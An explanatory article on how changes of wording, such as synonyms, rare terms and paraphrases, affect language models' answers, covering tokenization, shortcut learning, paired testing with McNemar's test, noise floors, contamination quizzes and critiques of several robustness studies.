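# How changes of wording affect language models' answers to technical questions

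## What a change of wording can do to a question

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them technical questions, such as which drug suits a condition, why a piece of code crashes, or whether a step in a proof holds. The same question can be worded in many ways. A doctor might write "hypertension" where a patient writes "high blood pressure", and both should get the same answer. But replacing "hypertension" with "hypotension", which differs by only two letters, changes the question to one about low blood pressure.

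Researchers make changes like these deliberately, using a technique called lexical substitution. They take a question whose answer they know, replace one or more words while leaving the rest unchanged, and compare the model's answers before and after. A model that answers the textbook wording correctly but fails on a plain paraphrase may have less medical knowledge than its exam score suggests. It may only have matched a familiar phrase to the text that usually follows it. Whether a result supports that suspicion depends on how the edit changed the question and, more basically, on how words enter a model.

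### Words, tokens and frequency

A language model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on that list. OpenAI estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Small differences in the text can produce different tokens. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of "world", which is token 1917 in the middle of a sentence but token 10343 when capitalized at the start of one. Nothing in those two numbers indicates that they stand for the same word, so the model can learn this only in training, if at all.

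Many tokenizers build their list of units with a method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from file compression. The program starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbours in a large body of text, merges the most common pair into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single units because their letters often appear together, while rare words stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, the program learns the units "low" and "er" from four words ("low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider"), so it splits the new word "lower" into "low" and "er".

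A word's frequency decides whether it stays whole or is split into smaller tokens, and its length has little to do with it. An illustration in Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes keeps the long word "undoubtedly" whole but splits "bestest". In Cook's example, "trumpet" is a single token, while "flugelhorn" is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the coined name "tiktoken" split into "t", "ik" and "token". Because the pieces can be as small as single characters, the tokenizer can encode practically any string, including a word that nobody has written before.

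The model uses the whole sequence of tokens to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a likely one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the calculation, building the answer one token at a time. The model learns to predict tokens through training, a very long series of small adjustments to its internal numbers, each of which makes the next token in some real text slightly more probable. Developers then train the model further to answer questions as well as continue documents. Many recent models also produce intermediate reasoning before the answer, which gives them room to work out what an odd word might mean, though this reasoning also consists of predicted tokens.

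A rare word therefore has two disadvantages. The tokenizer splits it into fragments that also occur in unrelated words, and the training text contains few sentences about it, so few of the adjustments made during training concerned it. There is some evidence that the shortage of sentences matters more. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined drug names in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model whose training text researchers can search. In a multiple-choice task, the model's answers depended more on the ending of a drug's name (the "-cillin" of ampicillin) when the drug appeared less often in that text. The correlation was weak, about −0.2, and close to zero when the questions were open-ended. The way the tokenizer split a name had no significant link with reliance on the ending.

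### Six edits to one question

The question "Which of these drugs treats hypertension: amlodipine, midodrine or atorvastatin?" has a settled answer: amlodipine, which lowers blood pressure. Midodrine raises blood pressure, and doctors prescribe it to people whose pressure drops when they stand up. Atorvastatin lowers cholesterol. Each row below changes only one term in the question.

| Kind of edit | Change | What a competent answerer does |
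|---|---|---|
| True synonym | "hypertension" becomes "high blood pressure" | Keeps the answer: amlodipine |
| Related but different term | "hypertension" becomes "high cholesterol" | Changes the answer: atorvastatin |
| Rarer term | "hypertension" becomes "hyperpiesia", an old word for the same condition | Keeps the answer, or asks what the word means |
| Similar-sounding term | "hypertension" becomes "hypotension" | Changes the answer: midodrine. Asks, if the context suggests a slip |
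| Invented word | "hypertension" becomes "plimbrost" | Rejects the question, or asks what was meant |
| Reversal of the task | "treats" becomes "worsens" | Changes the answer: midodrine |

Using the synonym is a meaning-preserving edit, which leaves the correct answer the same. So is using the rare term, provided it means the same thing. Swapping in "high cholesterol", "hypotension" or "worsens" is a meaning-changing edit, which changes the correct answer. Using an invented word such as "plimbrost", a pronounceable string that occurs in no known text, makes the question impossible to answer.

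Context can change the right response in several of these rows. If a user has just reported a blood pressure of 180 over 110 and then types "hypotension", a good doctor would ask whether they meant "hypertension" before naming a drug. "Hypertenson" is not a word either, but it is so plainly a typo that it makes sense to read it as "hypertension" and answer.

Rare terms cause the most trouble, because an obscure near-synonym often means something slightly different from the word it replaces. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) started from an exercise on LeetCode, a website of coding problems, which asks for the number of segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. They then replaced "characters" with increasingly specialised nouns: scalars, glyphs, graphemes, phonemes, morphemes. A grapheme is a unit of writing, so a program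 that counts the stretches between spaces gives the same total for graphemes as for characters. But a phoneme is a unit of sound and a morpheme is a unit of meaning. It is unclear what "non-space morphemes" would be, so the reasonable reply is to ask what the term means.

All six models in that study, mid-2025 systems such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced the same program every time, one that split the text at the spaces. That is right for graphemes but hard to defend for morphemes, though Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that the instructions demanded Python code and so left little room for a clarifying question. All five edits swapped a common noun for a technical one, but they ranged from preserving the question's meaning to destroying it. Anyone who scores all five alike will count some good answers as bad or some bad ones as good.

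### Surface cues and understanding

A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as a keyword or a word ending, that predicts an answer but doesn't determine whether it is right. For example, most names ending in "-cillin" belong to penicillin-type antibiotics, so text about infections tends to follow them. A model that has learned only to predict text can often predict such text from the ending alone, as Mo and colleagues found with names they invented.

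Relying on cues is reasonable. The World Health Organization standardises drug-name endings to indicate the class of the drug, and pharmacists use them too. But a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. "Hypertension" and "amlodipine" often appear together in medical writing, and a program with nothing but that association would get the original question right. It would probably also get the synonym right, since "high blood pressure" often appears with "amlodipine" too. It might even answer correctly for "hypotension", which is associated with midodrine in the same way. The program is most likely to fail when the edit introduces "worsens", because the question then asks for the opposite but still contains "hypertension", which the program associates with amlodipine.

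This suggests a testable working definition of "understanding", under which a model understands a question to the extent that its answers follow the question's meaning when the wording changes. This standard is behavioural, so a model could meet it in full without having any inner experience. A model may also meet it only partly, or meet it for questions about blood pressure but not for questions about phonology.

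The standard has to allow for unfamiliar words. A nurse who has never come across "hyperpiesia" can understand blood pressure and still be unable to answer the version of the question that uses the rare term. A model may likewise fail that version only because it doesn't know the word, so asking what "hyperpiesia" means counts as a competent reply, but confidently naming the wrong drug does not.

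### Where the worry comes from

The standard cautionary tale is about Hans, a horse that a retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans seemed to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (English edition, 1911), the psychologist Pfungst reports tests in which he varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which should have made no difference. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. With large blinders on, he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head at the correct tap, which von Osten made without knowing it. Hans did just as well when Pfungst kept silent instead of asking the question.

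A century later the same problem appeared in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a program can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The same check fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply the second sentence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set of such pairs, called HANS. They tried four models that had scored well on the ordinary test, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. On HANS, all four were nearly always right when word overlap gave the correct answer, but when it gave the wrong one, most scores fell below 10%, where guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored zero on the pairs where the edit only swapped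 subject and object.

The training data strongly encouraged this. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that fitted the overlap rule and only 261 that broke it. When they added examples like those in HANS to the training set, the failures became less severe. The result shows that a high score can rest on a shortcut. But the models were small, and each had learned the task from one narrow collection of sentence pairs, so the result is poor evidence of how a 2026 model handles a medical question.

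Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many such failures are cases of shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In one of their examples, a program detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal marker on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

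Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the shapes changed corners, because it had learned to use position and ignore shape. The ordinary test could not reveal this, since position and shape matched in every picture. Revealing it takes a test that changes one without the other, which is the reason for editing questions. Geirhos and colleagues caution against crediting a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result well enough, but they state explicitly that this does not mean networks lack such abilities.

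### Two opposite errors

In image recognition, reliance on a shortcut can cause two kinds of error. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels or rotating the object in it may change a network's label, though any person sees the same thing. A network may also report a guitar with high certainty when shown an abstract pattern of curves. Geirhos and colleagues trace both errors to the network's dependence on certain features. It will make mistakes when something disturbs those features, even if the object is the same, and will give the same label when the features are present without the object.

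With questions, the corresponding errors are changing the answer when the new wording means the same thing and keeping it when the new wording calls for a different answer. A model makes the first error if it answers "amlodipine" when asked which drug treats hypertension but "midodrine" when the question uses the synonym "hyperpiesia". It makes the second if it still answers "amlodipine" when asked which drug worsens hypertension. Ismailov and Asanova make the same distinction when they ask that models tolerate a typo but respond to a change from "max" to "min".

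Reducing one kind of error can increase the other, so a test for only one of them is easy to pass for bad reasons. A program that always printed "amlodipine" would be right on the synonym and rare-term edits and wrong on the other four.

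## How to tell an effect of wording from noise

Researchers count either kind of error by comparing a model's answers to the same questions in two wordings. They have to compare the answers question by question, because answers that turn wrong and answers that turn right cancel out in the average scores. They also have to show that the wording caused the changes, since models sometimes answer differently even when nothing has changed.

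### The paired test

The usual design is a paired test, in which every edited question has its own original as a partner:

1. Collect questions with known answers and record how the model answers each one.
2. Make the same kind of edit to every question, such as replacing one ordinary word with a synonym.
3. Check that the edit had the intended effect. After a meaning-changing edit, work out the new answer.
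4. Give the edited questions to the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings.
5. Compare the answers question by question.

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 questions right in the original wording and 152 right after rewording. The pairs might divide like this:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 140 | 20 | 160 |
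| Wrong originally | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

The score falls from 80% to 76%, a net loss of 4 points. But 32 answers change between right and wrong, so the flip rate is 16%.

In real results too, changes to individual answers can cancel out in the average score. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a tool that makes small edits to test questions, such as swapping easily confused words like "their" and "there". On a science test, this swap changed about fifty of each model's answers but left every model's average score almost unchanged. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased short factual questions for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Its score moved by 0.1 points, but the most common verdict across the paraphrases differed from the original verdict on 14% of questions. That figure includes changes between a wrong answer and no answer,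 so it may be higher than the flip rate.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to check whether a net loss like the one in the example could be due to chance. It uses only the 32 pairs that changed, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, the other pairs carry no information about a difference. If rewording had no effect on balance, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. With b changes from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the statistic is:

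(b − c)² / (b + c) = (20 − 12)² / (20 + 12) = 64 / 32 = 2.0

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16). Researchers usually want p below 0.05, so this loss is weak evidence that the rewording made the model's answers worse. With few changed pairs, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) does. Here the exact calculation gives p ≈ 0.22.

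The result depends heavily on how many answers changed in each direction. If eight answers had gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the net loss would still be 4 points, but the statistic would be 8.0 and p would be about 0.005.

A researcher who tests twenty edits that have no effect should expect about one to produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) therefore adjusts its p-values for all 40 comparisons.

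McNemar's test detects only a net change in the number of correct answers. If 16 answers had turned wrong and 16 had turned right, the statistic would be zero, even though 32 answers changed. Testing whether the wording caused those changes requires a different comparison.

### The noise floor

Running the original questions twice shows how many answers change through noise alone. For example, say that rewording 200 questions changes 32 answers, or 16%. If rerunning the original questions changes 15% of the answers, noise could explain that result. If rerunning them changes only 2%, the rewording probably caused most of the 32 changes.

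The noise floor depends on how close the questions are to the limit of what the model can do. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, two runs will score differently on it half the time. At 90%, they will score differently 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and at 100% they never will. A noise floor measured on an easy test is therefore a poor estimate of the noise floor on a hard one.

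In *Calculation and rejection diverge*, Claude Opus 5, a model from 2026, judged 18 flawed mechanics problems twice under the same conditions. It rejected a similar number each time, nine and then eight, but its verdict changed on seven of the 18 problems. It never rejected the valid versions of those problems, so all 18 of those verdicts stayed the same. The sample is small, but the results match what the arithmetic predicts.

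Some noise remains even at temperature zero, the setting many researchers use to try to remove it. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks that required calling the right software function with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times at temperature zero, then tried four harmless changes to the prompt, such as adding labels around the request.

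| Model | Tasks whose result changed at least once in ten identical runs | Results that differed between two harmless versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.9–3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 0.3–1.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.7% | 2.7–4.4% |

Chen and colleagues report that the prompt changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as the reruns, but the two measurements aren't comparable. They measured reruns by the spread of the average score over 150 tasks, and prompt changes by the spread of differences on single tasks. The second spread would be about twelve times as large (the square root of 150) even if the underlying variation were the same. The last column of the table converts their prompt figures back into flips. On that basis, the wording of the prompt clearly mattered for the smallest model and probably for Gemini, but the larger Llama model shows no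 effect beyond noise.

The gap between the effect of wording and noise is much bigger in other systems. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 across ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. These figures are comparable because both measure the spread of scores for the same images.

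The number of reruns also has to match the number of paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases rose from one to five. Some of that increase would appear even with identical wording, because every extra run is another chance for an unstable answer to change. A claim that a model changed its answer at least once in five paraphrases needs a baseline of five reruns with identical wording.

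Timing can also mislead, since a company may change its service between runs. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated 50 prompts 30 times on each of four configurations of GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all within one day. The runs alternated between configurations so that a temporary problem would not affect just one of them.

### What else an edit can change

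If answers flip more often than noise would explain, the edit affected the answers. But the edit may have changed the question's meaning, so the flips don't show that the model failed to recognise an equivalent question.

Faghih and colleagues took more care than most to check that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared too many words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each remaining paraphrase requested the same information, and a second model checked that the paraphrase and the original implied each other. Finally, people compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% were equivalent, depending on the test. That is a good result, but it would still leave 4 to 16 doubtful pairs among 200 questions, and 16 could account for half the flips in the worked example.

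Relying on a language model alone to check that a rewording preserves meaning is riskier. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, and it accepted a rewording of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". In Tran's test of the judge, it rated 67% of the edits meant to preserve meaning as equivalent, but also 15% of the edits that deliberately changed the content. When a language model also grades the answers, its inconsistency adds to the flips, so a measurement of the noise floor should include a second round of grading.

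An edit can preserve the meaning and still make a sentence longer or stranger. For example, replacing "hypertension" with "hyperpiesia" swaps a common word for a very rare one. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) raises this objection to some tests for memorised text. A model may assign a lower probability to a sentence after a synonym swap because the synonym is rarer, rather than because it has memorised the original.

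In multiple-choice tests, a model may choose an option because of its position or phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a small model that did not choose the correct option when it was worded "charge of -3" but did when it was worded "negative three charge". Other answers changed from right to wrong after rewording, and some of these changes showed that the model had chosen the right answer only because of its phrasing. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by editing the question but not the options. Some researchers instead replace the correct option with "none of the others", which tests whether the model depends on seeing a familiar answer.

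### Control edits

A matched control edit separates the effect of the change under study from the effects of anything else the edit alters. To test whether a model depends on the word "hypertension", a researcher could replace it with a rare synonym in one version of the questions and replace an unimportant word with an equally rare synonym in another. If both versions lead to the same number of changed answers, the rarity of the new words is a better explanation than any special role for "hypertension".

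*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that instructions to consider several approaches made models produce 3.0 to 6.7 times as much reasoning, depending on the phrasing. Control text of the same length left the amount between 0.96 and 1.05 times the baseline, which rules out prompt length as the cause.

Controlling for the size of an edit can also change a conclusion. *ChainCheck* (2026) studies systems that judge whether a set of documents contains enough evidence to answer a question. When the researchers matched the size of the edits they compared, several measured effects changed considerably, and one near zero went from −0.084 to +0.066. The corrected figures are still uncertain because many of the test items were related to one another.

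### Metamorphic testing

Researchers can also state in advance how two answers should be related, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. It is useful when nobody has an answer key, because a program can check the relation by comparing the answers only with each other.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule that if two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must also be related in a certain way. For example, the output should stay the same when the input is paraphrased, but it should usually change when a negation or an antonym is introduced. They collected 191 such rules from 44 papers. One of these rules requires the same answer when the text is unchanged, so testing it measures noise.

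They tried 36 of the rules on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all older models, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests broke the rule. But when they examined 937 of these cases by hand, only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms arose because fixed rules are hard to apply to natural language. For example, swapping a word for a listed synonym doesn't always preserve the meaning.

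The method can also miss wrong answers. A model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a question passes a rule that requires equal answers. A rule that requires different answers can fail too, because the new answer may be wrong. If "treats" becomes "worsens" in the hypertension question, a model that switches from amlodipine to atorvastatin passes, even though atorvastatin does not worsen hypertension. When an edit changes the meaning of a question, it is therefore better to work out the new correct answer where possible.

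### Detecting memorised wording

A model may do better on the original wording because it was trained on that wording. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training text, can inflate the model's original score and so make the model look fragile when the questions are reworded.

If researchers can see the probabilities a model assigns to text, they can compare a sentence they suspect was in its training text with altered versions of it. The choice of comparison matters here too. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tested a small OLMo-2 model on twelve famous lines known to be in its training text. The model's probabilities separated these lines from one- or two-word edits of them with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.94 when the same lines were compared with newly written modern sentences, which differed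 from them in more than familiarity.

Companies often don't disclose the probabilities their models assign to words. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The model has to pick the exact original of a test item from a list that also includes three versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of the provided options". In one example, the original says a hotel company "has announced it is investing" money, and an altered version says it "has revealed it is allocating" money. Since the versions mean the same thing, a model that keeps choosing the original was probably trained on it.

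A model might also just like option B, so Golchin and Surdeanu first give it a quiz made only of altered versions. They find the positions it chooses less often than chance would predict, then put the originals there. Their lower estimate of contamination corrects for the remaining guesses:

κ = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If a model picks the original 80% of the time when it is in position B, and picks B 10% of the time when the original is absent, κ is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.78.

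The quiz is reliable only if its alternative wordings are good. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied a version of it to GPT-4 and PaLM2 and found very different levels of contamination across languages for the same test. It suggests that the models may have written poor alternatives in some languages, which would make the original easier to spot.

### The tax-law study

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) applied the quiz to SARA, a collection of short cases about United States tax law. SARA's two tasks are to decide whether a claim about a case is true and to calculate the tax.

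Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the altered versions. It could replace "equal" with "equivalent", but had to keep all names, dates, amounts, negations and legal terms. "Taxpayer" could not become "filer", for example, because that might change the legal meaning. The new words also had to sound natural in a tax statute, so that the original would not stand out by its style.

The researchers then made several kinds of new test. In one, they paraphrased cases and kept the answers the same. In another, they changed the amounts of money by up to 30% and recalculated the answers. They also changed the numbers in the tax rules themselves, both alone and together with the amounts in the cases. The results below are for the task of judging claims, after paraphrasing and after a change to the amounts alone:

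| Model | Contamination estimate | Accuracy before and after paraphrasing | Accuracy before and after changing amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5–92.0% | 92 → 89 | 99 → 86 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 67.1–73.0% | 86 → 92 | 96 → 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7–61.0% | 90 → 90 | 98 → 84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8–37.0% | 89 → 86 | 80 → 82 |
| GPT-4o | 24.5–29.0% | 85 → 86 | 80 → 80 |

Across all twelve models in this part of the study, paraphrasing lowered average accuracy by less than one point, while changing either the amounts or the rules lowered it by about ten. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that the models handle new wording well and that contamination had inflated their scores.

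The contamination estimates call for some caution. All the altered versions start from the same original, so the original tends to share more words with each of them than they share with one another. A capable model might find the original by comparing the options, without having seen it before. That could help explain why newer models did so well on the quiz. Giving them the same quiz on newly written cases would show how often they can find the original by comparison alone.

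The paraphrasing result doesn't rule out memory either. The old answers were still correct, so a model that recognised the case behind the new wording could have repeated what it remembered. The scores are also averages, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

Changing the amounts is a better test of memory, but it may also have made the questions harder. The false claims in the new version were only about 1% to 5% away from the correct tax, so a rough calculation would often miss the error. On the task of calculating the tax, which had no false claims, the average fell by only about five points, from 58% to 53%, though ten of the twelve models did worse.

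Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had the models translate each case into a logic program, and separate software did the calculation. With this method, Gemini 3 Pro scored 98% on the claims both before and after the amounts changed, and GPT-5.2 went from 96% to 95%. The models could evidently read the new amounts correctly but had trouble working out the answer themselves.

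## Rewording that should leave the answer unchanged

In the tax-law study, paraphrasing lowered the average score by less than a point, but the rewriter had to keep every legal term, name and number. Studies that allow the rewriter more freedom report larger losses. A loss may come partly from the model and partly from the rewriting, so its size is hard to interpret without reading the reworded questions.

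### Synonyms in general examinations

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports how 23 models did on three tests, each given in its original wording and in two reworded versions. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from a tiny version of Google's Gemma 3 to Qwen3-235B. They include GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the largest model in either family.

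MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Each SQuAD question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. AMEGA has open-ended questions about 20 patient cases written by physicians. Another language model marks the answers against clinical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

For the first reworded version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words throughout each item with synonyms, with instructions to preserve the meaning, keep specialist terms and, on SQuAD, leave the answer in the passage unchanged. For the second version, a program looked for sentences with a standard alternative structure, such as active sentences that could become passive, and Llama 3.3 rearranged them while keeping the words.

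| Test | Average loss after synonyms | Average loss after restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy, out of 100) | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA (marks, out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Mistral-Large (November 2024) scored 80.0% on the original MMLU questions, 70.6% after the synonym edits and 78.0% after restructuring. The drop from synonym edits was statistically significant in 22 of the 23 models (McNemar's test, p < 0.001), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The exception was the smallest model, which had scored only 13% before the edits.

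Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract command of language. Their own example is a reason for caution, because the rewriter ignored the instruction to keep specialist terms. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory. The synonym version changed this to "Ladder of necessities". It also changed a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", the name of another psychological theory, to "Anticipation-benefit". The restructured version left all four options unchanged.

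The 7.7 points therefore include both the effect of changing ordinary words and the effect of losing a technical term in an unknown number of questions. Kostić and colleagues don't report having people check the synonyms.

A rough calculation shows how many spoiled questions it would take to produce the whole loss. Suppose that rewriting makes a share *f* of the questions unanswerable, so that the model can only guess among four options, and has no effect on the rest. A model that originally scored *a* percent then loses:

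*f* × (*a* − 25) points

GPT-5-mini scored 80.0% and lost 9.3 points, which gives an *f* of about 17%. If the rewriter had ruined one question in six, that would explain the whole loss, even if GPT-5-mini were not fragile. By the same calculation, even the 2% to 8% of doubtful paraphrases that remained after the careful checks by Faghih and colleagues could lower a model's score from 80% by between one and four points.

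A clumsy synonym rarely makes a question unanswerable. A student who had learned about Maslow would probably recognise "Ladder of necessities" as the hierarchy of needs and choose it. A model that can name the idea in the usual words but misses this phrase has a real weakness, though a milder one than not knowing the theory. Because most faulty edits do only partial damage, the rewriter could be responsible for the whole effect only if it had made faulty edits to far more than one question in six.

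The same formula also casts doubt on Kostić and colleagues' inference that greater size can make a model more fragile on MMLU. They found that larger models lost more points (a correlation of 0.84), but a model that already scores close to the 25% expected from guessing has few points to lose. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. The last column below divides each model's synonym loss by the part of its original score above 25%.

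| Model | Original MMLU score | Loss after synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 69.6 | 10.2 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |

In three of the four families, the larger model lost a clearly smaller share, and in the fourth the shares were about equal. So the odd wording seems to have affected the stronger models slightly less. The order of the models on MMLU also barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). If a few models had owed their scores to memorised wording, they should have fallen further than the others and dropped in the ranking. It seems more likely that the synonyms made the test harder for all the models.

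On SQuAD, where the rewriter had to preserve the answer, synonyms did only slightly more harm than restructuring. This hints that damaged terms and answer options caused much of the harm on MMLU. But SQuAD also supplies the passage, so models may be steadier there because they don't have to recall anything. Rerunning MMLU with reworded questions and unchanged options would separate the two explanations.

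The two edits also differ in size, which weakens the comparison between words and sentence structure. The synonym edit could change every content word in an item. The restructuring edit applied only to main clauses, and only in sentences that fitted one of eight patterns, so it may have changed some questions very little. *ChainCheck* found that matching the size of edits altered several of its results. The data support the claim that the synonym version was harder, but they don't establish that models are more sensitive to words than to grammar.

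On the clinical cases in AMEGA, only nine of the 23 models had a statistically significant loss from synonyms. GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B each lost at most 0.3 marks out of 50. A long case describes the patient in many ways, so a poorly chosen synonym still leaves plenty of other information, which a one-sentence exam question lacks.

### Broader and narrower words

In *Prompt Engineering*, a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen, Schreiter (2024) tested whether replacing words with more specific ones helps models answer technical questions. Schreiter took the replacements from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns and verbs in hierarchies from general to specific, with "dog" above "poodle" and "run" above "jog", for example.

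Schreiter gave each noun and verb a specificity score, adapted from earlier work by Bolognesi and colleagues:

*S* = *d* − log((1 + *n*) / *N*) − log(*l*)

Here *d* is the word's distance from the top of the hierarchy, *n* is the number of narrower entries below it, *N* is the number of entries in the whole hierarchy, and *l* is the number of meanings the word has. A word scores high if it lies deep in the hierarchy, covers few narrower words and has few meanings. (The thesis prints a plus sign before the first logarithm. That would reward broad words, and the scores it reports fit a minus.)

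For every noun that had enough alternatives, a program picked the least specific alternative, the most specific and one in between. It then replaced 33%, 67% or 100% of these nouns at each level of specificity, which made nine new versions of each question. The procedure for verbs was the same. Schreiter also tried adjectives, but so few questions contained enough of them (four in the arithmetic test) that the results mean little.

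The four models were Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-Large 2 and the much smaller Granite 13B and Flan-T5-XL, all released by 2024. They answered very hard science questions from GPQA, school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, and MMLU questions on science, medicine and law.

Replacing nouns lowered scores, but how specific the new nouns were made little difference. Replacing every eligible noun lowered Mistral-Large 2's average accuracy by 0.154 when the new nouns were the least specific, and Llama 3.1's by 0.117 when they were the most specific. Schreiter correlated specificity with score for each model on each test, and only one of the twelve correlations for nouns was statistically significant.

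The scarcity of significant correlations doesn't show that models are generally resilient to this kind of substitution, although the thesis interprets it that way. If broader and narrower nouns do equal damage, the correlation with specificity is zero, however large the damage is.

On the arithmetic problems, however, more specific verbs went with lower scores for Flan-T5-XL (a correlation of −0.78), Mistral-Large 2 (−0.87) and Llama 3.1 (−0.89). Each correlation is based on only ten averages, and about one of the 24 correlations should look significant by chance. The results for Llama and Mistral still remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

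Schreiter suggests that specific verbs make the logical steps harder to follow. Readers often use the verbs in a story problem to decide whether to add or subtract, so a more specific verb can add information that they have to account for in the arithmetic. If "Tom gives Ann three apples" becomes "Tom lends Ann three apples", a reader may wonder whether Ann returns them before the end of the story.

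Broader and narrower terms aren't true synonyms. The thesis describes "sepsis" as a more specific synonym of "infection", but it also explains that sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection and that confusing the two could delay treatment. Replacing "infection" with "sepsis" in a question about treatment may change the answer, so a fixed answer key will mark some correct replies wrong. Changing all the dogs in an arithmetic problem to poodles, however, leaves the total the same.

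Some replacements were also unrelated to the original meaning. "Cell" can refer to a unit of life, a prison room or a battery, so Schreiter had Llama 3.1 identify the intended meaning before looking for alternatives. In a check on nouns and verbs, Llama was right 79% of the time. Every question in the study had at least three replaceable words, so if the errors were independent, perhaps half the questions or more contained a word chosen for the wrong meaning under full replacement (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51).

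Schreiter also reports a range of specificity in which models perform best, but the method can't support that finding. Schreiter counts correct answers at each level of specificity in the original questions, and that count will peak wherever the questions are most common. Finding a best range would require the percentage of correct answers at each level.

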